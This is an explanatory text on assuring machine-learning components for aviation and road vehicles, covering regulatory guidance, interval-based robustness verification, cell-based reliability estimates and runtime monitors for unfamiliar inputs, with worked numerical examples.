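Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the main guidance for cars and autonomous systems appears to name arguments from implicit bias as acceptable evidence, or to rule them out. EASA comes closest to asking for such an argument. In 2021, it described the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on sampled data "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data" (Aviation Today, 2021).

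EASA's guidance is still developing. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning dates from March 2024. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and in June 2026 it published a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper that also covers reinforcement learning and systems with little or no human intervention. The specifications were still a proposal in September 2026. That month, EASA (2026) suggested questions that aviation authorities could ask applicants, including how they had verified that the model has the required "generalisation and robustness properties".

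It is less clear how an applicant should answer. EASA made generalisation guarantees one of three main topics of a research project on approving machine learning. According to the project's final report, the concept papers leave several areas where further research is needed to find practicable means of compliance. A PAC-Bayes bound seems to suit the request because it gives a number and a confidence level, but it would not cover flight conditions outside the distribution of the examples.

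The University of York, which developed the AMLAS method for machine learning safety cases, also publishes broader guidance on autonomous systems. Under its *Verification of the learned model*, developers need evidence for every defined operating scenario, from either dynamic testing or static analysis of the learned algorithm. A theorem about what training tends to produce is neither, but the calculation on the four training points could arguably count as static analysis, because the engineer examines the weights of the finished network.

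Theory could also help to fill a gap in the University of York's guidance. Developers are supposed to identify what might make a learned component deviate from its required behaviour in operation, but the practical guidance in *Identifying machine learning deviations* reads only "To be determined". If developers knew that a network tends to learn the minimum-degree interpolator, for example, they would know which withheld combinations to suspect, even if they could not use that tendency as proof of safety.

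For road vehicles, the relevant document is the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024). It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It covers the principles of machine learning but does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so a developer would have to justify any theorem about the network separately.

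### Proving a property for a whole region

Formal verification analyzes the trained network, so it needs no theory of training. It most often proves local robustness, meaning that the predicted class stays the same throughout a small region around a given input.

One simple method calculates the range of possible values at each step. Suppose a network predicts the positive class when

max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂) − max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

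is positive, and we want to check all inputs within 0.1 of (1, 1) in each coordinate. The first term lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second between 0 and 0.2. The output is therefore at least 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which proves that the class is positive for infinitely many inputs at once.

The true minimum in this region is 1.8, because the two terms cannot reach their worst values together. This imprecision matters for larger regions, where the method can prove that the class stays the same only for changes smaller than 0.5, although it does so for all changes smaller than 1. Exact methods avoid this imprecision by treating the question as a logical problem for a solver. Their main limitation is that they scale poorly with the size of the network and the number of input features (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in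 System Assurance*).

A proof of this kind does not depend on the input distribution or on how the network was trained. It covers slightly altered versions of an input chosen in advance, but not a sketch of the same object or an unfamiliar road layout. It also does not show that the network's answer is correct, since the network may give the same wrong answer for all of those versions.

### Combining robustness with frequency of use

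A safety case usually needs a failure rate, which a collection of local proofs does not provide. Dong and colleagues' reliability assessment model estimates one by dividing the input space into small cells. Each cell should be small enough for all its inputs to have the same right answer. The assessor estimates the share of each cell that the network misclassifies and weights it by the cell's probability in the operational profile:

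probability of misclassification = sum over cells of (probability of the cell) × (share misclassified)

This is the failure-rate sum from the discussion of testing, with local robustness evidence now supplying the failure probabilities. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Cells | Share misclassified | Probability in first profile | Probability in second profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.01% | 90% | 85% |
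| Rain | 1% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Roadworks | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

The overall rate is about 0.16% under the first profile and 2.6% under the second. The assessor can recalculate it for a new profile without retesting the network if the existing cells cover the new conditions and the conditions within each cell stay the same.

Earlier Bayesian methods required prior knowledge but did not include a way to obtain it. Dong and colleagues see the result as a source of that knowledge. They tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input features, so most cells will contain no data, and an assessor has to make assumptions about them. A theory of what the network does between and beyond its training examples could replace some of these assumptions, but only if the theory applies to the network being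 assessed.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor checks inputs while the system is running and switches to a safer fallback when an input looks unfamiliar. It might measure how far the network's internal features for an input are from those for the training data. It does not have to predict what the network would have done, so it can help where nobody has a usable theory.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that a monitor flags 95% of them along with 1% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, the monitor correctly flags 950, misses 50 and raises 990 false alarms. More than half of the alarms are false, so the fallback must be safe to use often. The 95% figure is also hard to justify, because testers can measure it only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of.

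The network's confidence is a poor signal for a monitor to rely on, because ReLU classifiers can become almost certain far from the training data. A monitor that checks each measurement separately would miss a new combination of familiar conditions, such as roadworks in snow.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour monitors that engineers can build and verify by conventional means, but acknowledge that this is often impossible. For example, a monitor for a self-driving car must detect other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning too. They therefore recommend several layers of different monitors and narrowly defined operating domains.

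Implicit-bias theory can make a monitor more specific by identifying where a particular network is likely to be wrong. For example, the monitor could flag inputs beyond the point where a straight-line continuation becomes too inaccurate, or in the gaps where a minimum-norm network produces tall spikes. If the theory does not describe the network, the monitor will flag the wrong inputs, so the engineer would still need a general check for unfamiliar inputs.
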